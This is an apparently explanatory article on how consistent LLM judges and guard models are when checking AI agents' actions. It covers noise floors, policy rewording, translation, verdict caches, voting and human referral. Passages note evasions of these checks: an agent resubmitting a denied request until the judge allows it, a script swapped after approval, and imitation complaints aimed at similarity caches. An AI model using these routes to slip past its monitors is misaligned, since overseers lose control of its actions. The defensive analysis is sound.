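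They used three kinds of rewrite that preserve meaning. One changes sentence structure, for example from active to passive. Another replaces words with synonyms of equal force. The third moves an exception from the middle of a rule to the front. In their example, a ban on sharing private information without verified authorisation becomes a rule that first permits sharing once someone has verified the authorisation, and then calls any other sharing a violation.

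A language model wrote the new versions, and three people checked them for changes in the strength of the obligation, its scope, its exceptions, who has to justify the action, the default verdict in case of doubt, and the implied level of risk. A version counted as equivalent only if all three agreed that none of these had changed. On the first attempt, 97% passed, and the researchers regenerated the rest until they passed too.

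Some verdicts would have changed even without a rewrite, so the researchers subtract the noise floor:

excess flip rate = flip rate after the rewrite − flip rate when the same input is rerun

The table shows the excess in percentage points. A negative number means that verdicts changed less often after a rewrite than between identical runs.

| Judge | Noise floor | Sentence structure | Synonyms | Exception moved | All three combined |
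|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 6.8% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 2.7 | 1.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.7% | 3.5 | 1.1 | 6.4 | 3.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 5.0% | 1.2 | 0.6 | 9.1 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1.1% | 10.4 | 5.8 | 6.6 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 6.3% | 0.0 | −1.5 | −0.8 | −0.8 |

GPT-5.4-mini changed 7% to 9% of its verdicts after each kind of rewrite, but nearly all of that is noise. Without the subtraction, it would wrongly look very sensitive to wording. Claude Haiku rarely changes a verdict on an identical input, but it does react to wording.

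Moving the exception had the largest effect on Claude Haiku and DeepSeek. DeepSeek's 9.1-point effect was measured on 200 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of 3.2 to 14.6, so the effect is probably real but its size is uncertain. In one case, an agent had republished a public-health article. DeepSeek rated this safe in all three runs under the original policy, so repeating the check did not reveal that the verdict depended on the policy's wording. It also rated the action safe after a change of sentence structure, but unsafe when the researchers used synonyms or moved the exception, on the grounds that the agent had not verified its right to use copyrighted text.

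Gemini 3 Flash also sometimes returned text that the software could not read as a verdict. The 7.6-point excess leaves those answers out, and counting each of them as a flip raises it to 26.6 points. At an enforcement point that fails closed, an unreadable answer blocks the action, so a formatting error could prevent a customer from getting a refund.

Text that doesn't affect the rules can also change verdicts. When the researchers added a version number and a review note to the policy, between 2.5% and 10.5% of verdicts changed, including changes due to noise. Most went from safe to unsafe, so an organization that adds a date and a reviewer's name to each new version of its policy may get slightly stricter verdicts.

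### Checking that the judge reads the policy at all

A judge that ignored the policy would pass every one of these rewriting tests, so Weng and colleagues also compared verdicts under a strict policy and a lenient one. Both policies covered the same risks, but the strict one told the judge to answer "unsafe" when in doubt, and the lenient one told it to lean towards "safe". A good judge should change many verdicts when the strict policy replaces the lenient one, all from "safe" to "unsafe".

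Switching the policy changed between 32% and 70.5% of each of the five judges' verdicts, and 515 of the 516 changes were from unsafe to safe. The judges clearly respond to the content of a policy. The researchers' numbers don't support their conclusion that judges react to real and cosmetic changes with "comparable strength". Even for Gemini 3 Flash, the judge most sensitive to rewording, a real policy change altered 35% of verdicts, while rewrites altered 7.6% more than noise did. The evidence does support a narrower claim, that an outsider who sees one changed verdict cannot tell which kind of edit caused it.

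The researchers also checked whether rewrites affected only debatable cases. Each case in the benchmark has two human labels, one under a strict reading and one under a lenient one. They called a case clear if the labels matched and ambiguous if they didn't. Depending on the judge, 18% to 43% of the flips that followed meaning-preserving rewrites were on clear cases. The range is 15% to 34% without the rewrites that moved an exception, which might draw more attention to one part of a rule.

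The 18% to 43% figures are shares of all flips, not error rates on clear cases. The excess flip rate is more informative. On clear cases it was 2.7 points for GPT-5.4-mini, 3.3 for Claude Haiku and 3.7 for DeepSeek, compared with 3.8, 4.0 and 3.3 on ambiguous cases. Rewording therefore affected cases that people find easy almost as much as those they find hard. A shop that edits its policy can't assume that only ambiguous cases, such as the kettle that takes nine minutes to boil, are at risk, because a new wording can move the judge's scores by much more than a rounding error does.

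### The Policy Invariance Score

Weng and colleagues combine their three tests in a Policy Invariance Score, which runs from zero to one:

score = max(0, 1 − 5 × (0.4E + 0.3(1 − D) + 0.3U))

E is the excess flip rate for rewrites that preserve meaning, with negative values counted as zero. D is the share of strict-to-lenient flips that go in the expected direction. U is the share of flips that occur on clear cases after an equivalent rewrite. For GPT-5.4-mini, E is 0.011, D is 0.992 and U is 0.18, which gives a score of 0.70. Claude Haiku scores 0.47 and DeepSeek 0.28. Gemini 3 Flash scores between 0.03 and 0.41, depending on how you count its unreadable answers.

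The score is a poor guide to how repeatable a judge's verdicts are, because the formula subtracts noise before applying penalties. This is why GPT-5.4-mini has the best score of the five despite having the highest noise floor. Subtracting noise makes sense for studying the effect of wording, but a customer who loses a refund because of noise is harmed as much as one who loses it because of wording.

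The third term is also a problem because it depends on the proportion of flips that fall on clear cases, not on the number of flips. GPT-5.6-sol's verdicts changed no more often after rewrites than between identical runs, so there is no evidence that wording caused its flips. Yet 31% of its flips after a rewrite were on clear cases, and this alone lowers its score to 0.54, which the researchers label "fragile". The researchers acknowledge that the weights reflect their own judgement, and they publish the components separately.

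The ranking also depends on the policy. Under the second safety policy, GPT-5.4-mini's excess went from the smallest among the four cheaper judges to the largest, at 6.1 points, and Claude Haiku's fell to 0.5. The researchers recommend testing a judge on the policy it will enforce.

*JudgeSense* (2026) also separates the effect of rewording from noise, by submitting each item twice with one prompt and twice with a reworded prompt. Rewording changed verdicts more than noise did, especially when the judge gave a rating instead of choosing between options. But in an earlier version of the benchmark, one supposedly equivalent prompt reversed the meaning of the answers, which inflated the disagreement for every judge. Weng and colleagues had people check their rewrites, which guards against such mistakes.

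### Rewording or translating the user's request

Customers word their requests in many ways and languages. Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote the 58 user instructions behind their 1,220 steps and kept everything else byte-for-byte identical, including the proposed tool call. Six versions were in English. One had typing errors, a person paraphrased another, and in the other four a model changed the vocabulary or made the text terse, casual, or long and polite. Five more versions were translations into German, French, Turkish, Swahili and Amharic.

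The table gives the average excess flip rate (the flip rate minus the placebo rate) for some of the guards, in percentage points. TS-Guard and ShieldAgent are models trained specifically to check agents' actions.

| Guard | Noise floor | English rewording | Translation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 1.7% | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| GLM 5.2 | 6.1% | −0.1 | 0.3 |
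| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0.7% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Nemotron 3.5 30B | 4.2% | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 3.8% | 1.4 | 3.9 |
| TS-Guard | 4.5% | 1.4 | 3.4 |
| ShieldAgent | 1.6% | 3.5 | 7.7 |

English rewording hardly mattered. No general-purpose model exceeded its noise floor by more than 1.4 points, on average across the six versions. Translation had a larger effect on most of the small models, and more so for languages with less training data. Among the nine guards with fewer than 13 billion parameters, the average excess rose from 1.5 points in French to 4.4 in Amharic. (The researchers did not test Claude Sonnet 5 or GLM 5.2 in Swahili or Amharic.)

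The four guards built for this job changed their verdicts more often than any other group. ShieldAgent changed 12.1% of its verdicts when the request was in Swahili. The researchers point out that the documented training data, prompts and benchmarks for these guards are in English.

A changed verdict may be better or worse than the original. Nemotron 3.5 30B blocked 4.7 percentage points more of the safe steps with German requests than with English ones, which would annoy customers. Nemotron Nano 9B caught 7.4 points fewer of the attacks with Amharic requests, which is more dangerous. But ShieldAgent wrongly blocked fewer safe steps in all five other languages than in English.

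Gemini 3.8 Flash's verdicts were perfectly stable because they did not depend on the user's request. When the researchers ran the model without showing it the request, it returned the same verdict on all 3,660 pairs. In this benchmark, the agent's history evidently contained everything the model needed. A guard whose verdicts don't depend on the request cannot be misled by its wording, but it also cannot use the request to work out whether the user wanted an unusual action. Such a guard would be useless for the refund policy, because the customer's words are the main evidence of a defect.

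The agent's notes may also cause some verdict changes. In about 60% of the steps, the history repeated most of the words of the original English request. TS-Guard's excess flip rate under translation was 4.1 points on those steps and 2.4 on the others. The researchers suggest that some guards change their verdicts when the request and the agent's notes are in different languages. Nemotron 3.5 30B showed the reverse pattern, perhaps because it is more likely to flag a foreign-language request when nothing else confirms it. The researchers found these patterns after the fact, and neither explanation has been tested directly.

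### Rewording the text under judgement

In a third group of experiments, researchers keep the policy the same and reword the text that the judge evaluates. For the shop, this would be the complaint. In *Guarding the Meaning*, Pinneri and Louizos (2025) paraphrased chatbot answers and gave them to six older guard models from the Llama Guard, Granite Guardian and ShieldGemma families. In one example, "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" got a safety score of 0.98, and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" got 0.41, which counts as unsafe.

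How often a paraphrase reversed a guard's verdict varied with the guard's original score. The rate was below 1% for answers the guard had confidently rated safe, between 24% and 83% for answers with scores in the middle, and between 36% and 75% for answers it had confidently rated unsafe.

These rates are not comparable with the ones above. An answer counts as flipped if any of its paraphrases changes the verdict, so testing more paraphrases raises the rate. If each paraphrase had an independent 5% chance of changing the verdict, an answer with ten paraphrases would flip about 40% of the time. Percentages such as 50.00 and 75.00 also suggest that some groups contained very few answers. The contrast between confident "safe" verdicts and middling ones is more reliable, and flips are again more common near the threshold.

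Small additions can matter more than paraphrases. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant asked judges to compare an answer with the same answer preceded by an apology and a refusal. GPT-4 Turbo almost always called the version with the apology safer. When the two answers came from different models, adding the apology shifted its preferences by only 15 points. All these judges date from 2024 or earlier, so the figures are mainly a reason to run the same test on current judges.

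Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, had six judges assess chatbot answers for six qualities, including whether they were safe, whether they were helpful and whether they contained warnings. One set of answers gave advice or made decisions in areas such as finance and hiring, and the other responded to requests involving violence, crime and similar harms. The researchers translated both sets from English into five languages and paraphrased the advice in ten ways.

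When judging whether advice was safe, Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching verdicts on different paraphrases of the same advice 78% of the time, and Claude Haiku 4.5 did so 85% of the time. The other four judges were above 97%. Part of the variation is probably noise, because the researchers left the temperature at its default and did not subtract a noise floor. Some paraphrases also made the advice more enthusiastic or more cautious, which could justify a different verdict.

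High agreement can also be misleading. GPT-4o-mini was 100% consistent across languages on the safety of advice because it gave every answer the same label. The researchers therefore also report Krippendorff's alpha, which is one for perfect agreement, zero for the agreement expected by chance, and impossible to calculate when there is only one label. A shop should make the same check, because a judge that approves every refund is also perfectly consistent.

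### Replacing one judge with another

Different judges disagree with each other far more often than most judges change their own verdicts on the same case. The judges tested by Vishnubhotla and colleagues agreed 74% of the time on the safety of English advice, with an alpha of −0.04, which is no better than chance. They agreed 92% of the time on violence and similar harms, with an alpha of 0.60.

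Much of the disagreement about advice seems to come from the word "safe". Claude Haiku 4.5 rated most of the answers unsafe on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice in regulated areas at all, but the other judges applied the criterion differently. A shop could have the same problem with "defect" if one model counts slow boiling as a defect and another doesn't, even if each model's verdicts are consistent.

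In Weng and colleagues' experiment, pairs of judges given the same policy and cases agreed between 63% and 88% of the time. Replacing a retired model with another company's could therefore change more than one verdict in ten, compared with a noise floor of a few per cent. A newer model from the same family might agree more closely with the old one, but that would also need testing. Rewrites also flipped mostly different cases for each judge, with an overlap below 20% between any two judges.

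### Why the studies seem to disagree

Rewording the policy moved some judges by up to ten points in one experiment, while rewording the request moved general-purpose models by at most 1.4 points in another. These results are compatible. The judge applies the policy to every case, so a small change in how it interprets a clause can affect many verdicts. The request is one piece of evidence among several, and in LinguaGuardBench the agent's history often repeated it. Rewording the complaint could matter much more in the refund example, where it provides most of the evidence.

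The experiments also used different models. GPT-5.6-sol was the only flagship model tested on rewritten policies, and its verdicts changed no more than noise would explain. Verdicts from Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 barely changed when the request changed. Stronger models may well give nearly the same verdicts under ordinary changes of wording, but no one has yet run all three kinds of test on the same judge. The evidence on repeatability is less encouraging, because GPT-5.6-sol's noise floor was almost as high as that of the much smaller GPT-5.4-mini.

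The policies in these experiments were also short. Weng and colleagues say they cannot draw conclusions about policies with hundreds of clauses or specialised legal terms, and many companies have such policies.

### What a small flip rate means for a long task

A flip rate of 1.7% sounds low, but an agent may make dozens of tool calls in one task. Suppose it makes 50, and a judge with Claude Sonnet 5's noise floor checks each of them. If the flips are independent, the chance that a second set of checks on the same calls differs somewhere is:

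1 − (1 − 0.017)^50 ≈ 0.58

At a rate of 1.7%, more than half of such tasks would get at least one different verdict. The chance would be 30% at Claude Haiku's original rate of 0.7% and 97% at GPT-5.4-mini's 6.8%. The 1.7% includes the effect of the whitespace change, so the rate for an exact repeat may be somewhat lower.

However, the flips are not independent, because they come from borderline cases and the calls in one task share the same request and much of the same history. A doubt that affects one call is therefore likely to affect others. Demirkiran and Ernstberger found that translation flips clustered within tasks. When they translated a request for a highly rated hotel in Paris into Turkish, TS-Guard went from blocking 12% of the task's 26 steps to blocking 92%. Placebo flips were also more common on steps where the agent's history repeated the request. These steps tend to come later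 in a task.

When borderline calls are bunched in a few tasks, a given task is less likely to be affected. If nine tasks in ten contain only clear calls, which never flip, and every call in the remaining tenth of tasks has a 17% chance of flipping, the average flip rate is still 1.7% and tasks still average 0.85 changed verdicts. But all the changed verdicts fall in that one tenth, so only about 10% of tasks differ instead of 58%. If borderline calls were scattered at random among tasks, the 58% would still hold. The average flip rate is the same in both cases, so a team needs to rerun whole tasks as well as single calls to tell them apart.

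The judge is much less reliable for customers in the affected tenth than its average suggests. Someone with five slow kettles might get a different mix of refunds and refusals each time the shop ran the checks, while the woman whose kettle leaks would always get a refund.

In a live system, the first changed verdict also affects the rest of the run. If the judge denies a call that it allowed last time, the agent may try another tool, ask the customer a question or give up. The two runs then contain different calls, so their later verdicts can't be compared one by one.

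## Stabilising verdicts with caches, votes and referral

A shop can make its refund decisions steadier without changing the judge. It can store each verdict for reuse, ask the judge several times and take the majority, send doubtful cases to an employee, or ask the judge a narrower question. Only storing verdicts makes them fully repeatable, and only when exactly the same case comes back.

### Storing a verdict and returning it

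A verdict cache is a store of past verdicts. For the refund check, it could work like this:

1. Code puts the request into a standard form. It sorts the fields, writes every amount the same way and removes details that cannot matter, such as double spaces.
2. It adds the context that the judge will see, such as the complaint, and the versions of the policy, the judge's prompt and the model.
3. It computes a hash of the result. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns text of any length into a short string, and in practice different texts never produce the same one. This string is the key.
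4. It looks up the key. If the store holds an unexpired verdict under that key, the cache returns it without calling the judge.
5. Otherwise it asks the judge, stores the verdict under the key and returns it.

If two identical requests arrive together, both may reach the judge and get different verdicts, so the cache should keep one verdict and return it for both. The cache should not store a denial caused by a timeout, because later identical requests would then be refused even after the judge had recovered.

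*AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) gives pseudocode for a cache of this kind, which hashes the context together with the action and drops entries after a set time. The hash does not include the policy or model version, so after either changes, such a cache would keep returning old verdicts until they expired or someone emptied it.

### Choosing what goes into the key

If the shop's cache key held only the product and the amount, the first approval of a refund for a $60 kettle would be reused for all the others, including one for a customer who dislikes the colour. The safe rule is to include everything the judge sees in the key. *Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026), a design for storing and reusing human approvals, lets the key omit an input only if a separate check covers it.

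Including everything in the cache key makes matches rare, because an agent's conversation grows with every step and two calls seldom share the same context. An order number or a timestamp in the key rules out matches between customers. *KGCache* (2026) reports that exact matching on two sets of test questions produced no matches, because no question appeared twice.

Yang handles growing conversations by sending the judge only the new text and a summary of its previous verdict, if less than 20% of the text has changed and all the changes are at the end. This saves tokens but makes the new verdict depend on the old one. The same conversation could get different verdicts depending on when the earlier checks took place.

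Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 recorded human decisions to see how often an exact match would have avoided a review. The last column of the table is their overall disagreement rate divided by the share of reviews avoided.

| Decision | Key, in addition to the policy version | Reviews avoided | Reused decisions that differed from the recorded one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merging code written by an agent | Repository, the change itself, results of automated checks | 0.9% | about 4% |
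| Publishing a machine translation | Source text, language pair | 16.8% | about 32% |
| Accepting a writing suggestion | Preceding text, prompt template | 72.0% | about 38% |

The most complete key produced the fewest but most reliable matches. The translation key omits the machine's draft and the writing key omits the suggestion, so people may have been deciding about different texts. People may also have judged the same text differently, so the disagreement rate isn't purely an error rate.

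A better way to get more matches is to show the judge fewer fields and drop the same fields from the key. The judge needs only the complaint and the product to decide whether there is a defect. Code can check the order number and the total refunded today. Many requests will then share a key if customers pick their complaint from a menu, but complaints in customers' own words will still seldom match.

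Cache matches are much more common within a single task. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) checks the system calls that a coding agent's tools make, which are requests to the operating system, for example to open a file or run a program. An average task required 28,167 decisions. Standing rules settled almost 97% of them, caches settled about 920, and the judge decided only 7.8.

Joos and Pradel's cache key contains the operation, the file or address, and whether the access is a read or a write. It omits the tool call and the agent's stated reason, both of which the judge sees. They limit the risk of reusing a verdict in the wrong context by discarding the cache at the end of each task, because a change to a system's start-up file may be necessary for one task and suspicious in another.

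### Expiry and changes of policy

A cached verdict can become wrong. Joos and Pradel describe an attacker who overwrites a script after the judge has approved running it. The cache then allows the altered script to run, although the script still needs approval for any new system call it makes. Adding a hash of the script's contents to the cache key would prevent this, as long as nobody can change the script between the check and its execution. An expiry time would be less reliable, because the attacker may need only seconds.

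If the cache key includes the policy version, old verdicts stop matching as soon as the policy changes. Bindschaedler and colleagues also fix the version at the start of each transaction, so it can't change halfway through. Each time a verdict is reused, they write a new record that points to the original decision, and they check that the original reviewer's authority is still valid. The version number should stay out of the text the judge reads, because Weng and colleagues found that such notes can change verdicts.

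But even correcting a typo in the policy empties the cache, as does replacing a retired model if the key contains the model version. The shop could keep the old verdicts to spare customers a sudden change, but some refunds would then depend on a judge it no longer runs and can't test.

### Matching by similarity of meaning

Some caches also return a stored answer when a new request is similar to an old one. They use an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If the similarity between two lists exceeds a threshold, the cache treats the requests as the same. A reworded complaint, which exact matching would miss, could then get the same verdict as the original.

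But similar complaints can deserve different verdicts. "It leaks from the base whenever I fill it" describes a defect, while "it leaks from the lid whenever I overfill it" probably doesn't. They share most of their words, and an embedding model may place them close together.

*Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (Cui, Ma and Tang, 2026) measured how often a cache gives wrong answers to ordinary queries. With a similarity threshold of 0.97 (1 means identical), the cache answered 66% of chat prompts, 23% of web searches and 16% of classification prompts. In the worst run across the five sets of queries, about 5.2% of all queries got a wrong answer. Raising the threshold to 0.99 reduced that to about 2.6% but halved the share of chat prompts the cache answered.

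Looser thresholds can make a cache look far more useful than it is. Kulkarni, Harkare and Suresh Babu (2026), in *Which Eviction Policy Should an LLM Cache Use?*, used a threshold of 0.55 and got matches for 51% to 60% of queries in two collections. A small language model checked a sample of these matches and judged that the old answer would also have served the new query in only 2.1% to 3.9% of them. The threshold is an extreme case, chosen to test how caches delete old entries. With another embedding model, the same threshold matched every query.

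Similarity caches can omit context too. The meaning of "Change the color to red" depends on what was drawn before it. *MeanCache* (2024) reports a test in which an open-source cache that ignored the conversation returned 54 wrong matches for follow-up requests, while a cache that checked the conversation returned three.

None of these experiments tested policy verdicts. A refund check has only a few possible verdicts, so a wrong match will often return the right verdict by chance. But someone who knows which complaint the shop approved can write a close imitation of it.

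Cui and colleagues built a cache, Surplus, that keeps wrong answers below a chosen share of queries. Whenever a query reaches the model, Surplus compares the fresh answer with the stored answer it might have reused. It also sends a small random share of its matches to the model to check them. Wrong answers stayed within the limit in all 15 combinations of query set and limit. With a limit of 1%, Surplus answered about a quarter of the chat prompts from the cache, but only 7% of the searches.

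That method would be hard to apply to an unstable judge. If the judge changes 5% of its verdicts on identical input, the audit would find disagreements in about 5% of cases even if every match were perfect. The limit also applies only to the average, so all the wrong verdicts could affect customers with the same unusual fault.

Another option is to have a model approve each near match before the cache reuses the answer. In *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026), Claude Opus 4.5 agreed with human labels on 99 of 100 near-match pairs. The approval runs in the background, so it doesn't delay requests, but the approving model is another judge with its own flip rate.

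### Stored mistakes and lasting denials

A cache doesn't make the judge more accurate. Suppose 200 customers choose the ready-made complaint "stopped heating after a week", and the judge is right about it 90% of the time. Without a cache, about 20 of them get the wrong verdict. With a cache, there is a 90% chance that none of them do and a 10% chance that all 200 do, so the expected number of wrong verdicts is still 20. But an employee who notices the mistake can correct all future verdicts by changing one cache entry.

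The cache in AgentBouncer let through two of the 340 attacks in Joos and Pradel's test. In one of them, the judge had allowed a harmless command to read a file about the computer's processors and extended that approval to everything in the same top-level folder. When a malicious tool later read a system setting from that folder, the judge therefore never saw the request. The setting was not very sensitive, but reusing such a broad approval could expose more sensitive data.

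The main safety benefit is that a denial holds when the agent tries again. Suppose the judge should deny a request but has a 10% chance of allowing it on each attempt. If the agent submits it five times and the judge decides afresh each time, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is:

1 − 0.9^5 ≈ 0.41

If the cache stores denials as well as approvals, the agent's chance of success stays at 10%. But if denials expire after an hour and the agent tries again every hour, its chance of success within a day rises to about 92%.

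An agent can also avoid an exact match by changing its request. Changing its stated reason makes no difference in AgentBouncer, because the cache key doesn't include it. A refund key must include the complaint, so the shop should copy it from the customer's message rather than let the agent summarise it. Code can also limit the number of attempts for each order.

### Majority voting

Another way to steady a verdict is to ask the judge three times and take the majority. If each call is right with probability p, and the calls are independent, the majority is right with probability:

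p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

The table shows the effect for three cases. The last two columns give the chance that two separate checks of the same case end in different verdicts.

| Chance that one call is right | Error with one call | Error with three votes | Two checks differ, one call each | Two checks differ, three votes each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 2.8% | 18% | 5.4% |
| 55% | 45% | 42.5% | 49.5% | 48.9% |
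| 20% | 80% | 89.6% | 32% | 18.6% |

Voting works well when a clear majority of the judge's calls give the right answer. It barely helps when the answers split almost evenly, and these cases cause most flips. If a single call is wrong 45% of the time, the shop would need about 270 calls per case to reduce the error to 5%. When the judge usually gets a case wrong, voting makes the verdict more repeatable but also more often wrong.

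The shop therefore can't predict from an average accuracy of 90% how much voting will help. If the judge is right 90% of the time on every case, a majority vote of three cuts the error to 2.8%. If it is always right on 90% of cases and always wrong on the rest, the error stays at 10% however many votes the shop takes.

The calls must also be able to return different verdicts. At temperature zero, or with batch-invariant computation, three identical calls will mostly or always return the same verdict, so the shop has to raise the temperature, vary the prompt or use different models. Weng and colleagues suggest voting across several equivalent wordings of the policy. They have not tested the idea, but it might average out some of the wording effects they found.

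In Joos and Pradel's experiments, a judge call took 3.3 seconds and cost $0.00048. Making three calls at once would triple the cost but add little delay. If the shop makes them one after another, it can stop when the first two agree. If each call is right 90% of the time, this reduces the average to about 2.2 calls.

Voting also works well with a cache. In the resubmission example, taking the majority of three votes on each attempt reduces the chance of a wrongful approval within five attempts from 41% to 13%. If the shop stores the first majority verdict and reuses it for later attempts, the chance falls to 2.8%.

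### Judges that make the same mistakes

Using different models should help if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, a task similar to checking whether a complaint meets a condition. The study counted an answer as correct if it was the one most of 100 people had chosen.

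The majority vote of the nine models was right on 72.0% of 1,000 items, and the best single model on 71.8%. Kohli estimates that nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94%. All nine models were wrong on 51 items. When they were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time.

Kohli expresses this as an effective number of independent votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

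Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 votes, and even an unlimited number with that correlation would be worth fewer than 2.6. People disagreed on many of the items, which partly explains the low accuracy. But when the models chose between two chatbot answers, the effective number of votes was only 2.0.

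Judges on other panels also shared errors. The ten judges in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) were equivalent to 3.51 independent ones, and changing the model family, prompt style or training seed did not eliminate the shared errors. In *SynthAVE* (2026), 21 combinations of model and prompt were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Error correlation was 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 across families, so adding another company's model helps more than adding another prompt. The *SynthAVE* panel outperformed each of its members, which Kohli's panel did not do in most tests. A shop should therefore compare a panel with its best single judge before paying for it.

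### Referring doubtful cases to a person

A split vote identifies a doubtful case even when the majority is unreliable, but referring split votes to a person doesn't catch errors the judge makes consistently. Suppose the shop calls the judge three times, acts only on unanimous verdicts and refers the rest to an employee. If each call is right 90% of the time, 27% of cases go to the employee and only 0.1% get a wrong automatic verdict. If each call is right only 20% of the time, 51% get a unanimous wrong verdict without reaching the employee.

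The shop can also keep its 90% threshold on the probability of "allow", refuse refunds only below 10% and refer everything in between to a person. Rounding could still move a case across either limit, but only between an automatic verdict and a human one. The margin between the two scores would have to change by about 4.4 to turn an approval directly into a refusal, whereas a tiny change could do so if the only limit were 50%.

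These percentages mean little unless the judge's confidence matches its accuracy. *Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) shows how to choose a confidence limit with a statistical guarantee. The user sets a target, such as 90% agreement with people, and collects a sample of cases with human verdicts. The method starts with the strictest limit, counts the judge's disagreements with people in cases above it, and calculates how high the true disagreement rate could plausibly be. It then relaxes the limit step by step, and stops before that upper estimate exceeds the permitted rate, which is 10% in this example.

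For example, suppose the shop accepts up to 5% disagreement and wants to be 90% sure of staying within it. The judge disagrees with employees on six of the 300 past complaints where its confidence is above 0.95. The upper estimate is about 3.5%, so a limit of 0.95 passes. The judge disagrees on 14 of the 360 complaints where its confidence is above 0.90. That is 3.9%, but the upper estimate is about 5.5%, so the shop keeps the limit at 0.95.

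Jung and colleagues tested the method on comparisons of two summaries, using three older models. A cheap model judged each pair first and passed the pair to a stronger model if it wasn't confident enough. With a target of 90% agreement, the system decided 55.7% of the cases and met the target in 90.8% of 1,000 repetitions. GPT-4 alone, with its verdict accepted whenever it reported at least 90% confidence, decided 89.6% of the cases but met the target in only 42% of repetitions.

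The guarantee covers the judge's average agreement with people across the cases it decides, not the verdict in any particular customer's case. It also holds only if new cases resemble the sample. They might not if a new product has an unfamiliar fault, or if an attacker writes complaints to make the judge confident. To meet the guarantee, the system left 44% of the cases undecided. Current judges may need to refer fewer, but the shop would have to measure that on its own complaints.

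Asking a judge to state its confidence works poorly. Jung and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo stated higher confidence in a right verdict than in a wrong one only about 55% of the time, barely better than chance. The probability the model assigned to its answer was higher for the right verdict 64% to 73% of the time. The researchers' method, which asks the model to imitate several human reviewers and measures how much the imitated reviewers agree, reached 72% to 76%.

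This is a weakness of the design in *Uncertainty-Aware, Risk-Adaptive Access Control for Agentic Systems using an LLM-Judged TBAC Model* (2025), which sends a request to a security officer if the request's risk score or the model's estimate of its own uncertainty is too high. The risk score is the sounder of the two criteria because it starts from fixed scores for each tool. A shop could similarly refer every refund above $50, however confident the judge is.

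Referral can also replace denial when a check can't be completed. Yang's system holds an action for review if it can't reach the judge or read the judge's answer. This is kinder to customers than refusing them, but during a long outage every affected request would join the employees' queue.

### Asking a narrower question

The question "Is this a defect?" leaves the judge to decide what counts as a defect. A fixed rubric defines as much of that as possible in advance. Databricks warns that a judge told only what to flag tends to flag too much, so the rubric should also list what not to flag. The shop's rubric could count a leak, a broken part or a failure to heat as a defect, but not a dislike of the colour or the noise.

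The shop can also restrict the form of the answer, as Databricks does with its flag and confidence score. Databricks also marks the text under review as untrusted, to discourage the judge from following instructions inside it. The judge prompt in *ToolFence* (2026) allows a third answer, "needs evidence", which the judge can return when a fact is missing instead of guessing. In other uncertain cases, the prompt instructs the judge to deny.

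A strict answer format prevents some failures. Kulkarni and colleagues asked their judge for a single word and could read all but two of 13,669 answers. Weng and colleagues, whose test produced Gemini 3 Flash's unreadable verdicts, requested a structured format but did not use the providers' tools to enforce it. The two studies used different models and tasks, so the format may not explain the whole difference.

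Neither a rubric nor an answer format makes the judge repeatable. Kulkarni and colleagues also sent 1,931 of their questions to a second service running the same type of model, with the same rubric and one-word answer format and a temperature of zero. Chance-corrected agreement between the two services was 0.826, where 1 is perfect.

Splitting one question into several can add variation. If the shop replaces the defect question with three smaller ones, and each answer independently has a 2% chance of changing, the chance that at least one changes is 5.9%. Splitting helps only if the smaller questions have clearer answers. For the slow kettle, the shop could define a boiling time of more than six minutes as a defect. The judge would then only have to find the boiling time stated in the complaint, and code could compare that nine minutes with the six-minute limit.

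## Using the model to write rules before the agent runs

Before any customer complains, somebody at the shop has to write a rule such as the six-minute limit on boiling time. A language model can draft such rules from the written policy. People or software then check the draft, and an ordinary rule engine applies the approved version to every tool call. As in Microsoft's first design, no model takes part in the verdict, so the same request and facts always get the same answer.

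Researchers often call this compiling the policy. The model may still translate the same policy differently each time, but the shop can inspect one translation before using it for all its customers, whereas a judge interprets the policy again for every refund.

### From a sentence to a rule

Suppose the shop's policy reads: "Refund at most $75, and only when the complaint describes a defect." The translation could go like this:

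1. The model splits the sentence into two requirements, one about the amount and one about the defect, and links both to the refund function.
2. It looks for the information that each requirement needs. The amount is in the tool call. Nothing in the call or the order database shows whether the kettle is defective, so the model marks that requirement as unresolved.
3. It writes the requirement about the amount as a rule.
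4. An employee compares the rule with the sentence, and software runs it on test cases.
5. The shop installs the approved rule, and the engine evaluates it before every refund.

In a simplified form of Datalog, a logic language for querying databases, the rule could look like this, where ":-" means "if":

```
WithinLimit(a) :- Refund(a), amount(a) > 0, amount(a) <= 75.
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), not WithinLimit(a).
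```

The first line defines a refund as within the limit if its amount is above zero and no more than $75. The second denies every other refund. A $60 refund passes this check and an $89 refund doesn't.

A more literal translation would deny a refund if its amount is above $75. Both versions give the same result on ordinary calls, but the literal one lets through a call with no amount, because there is nothing to compare with the limit. The compiler for such rules in *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) therefore favors writing approval requirements as conditions that must hold before a call can proceed, so that a missing fact blocks the call.

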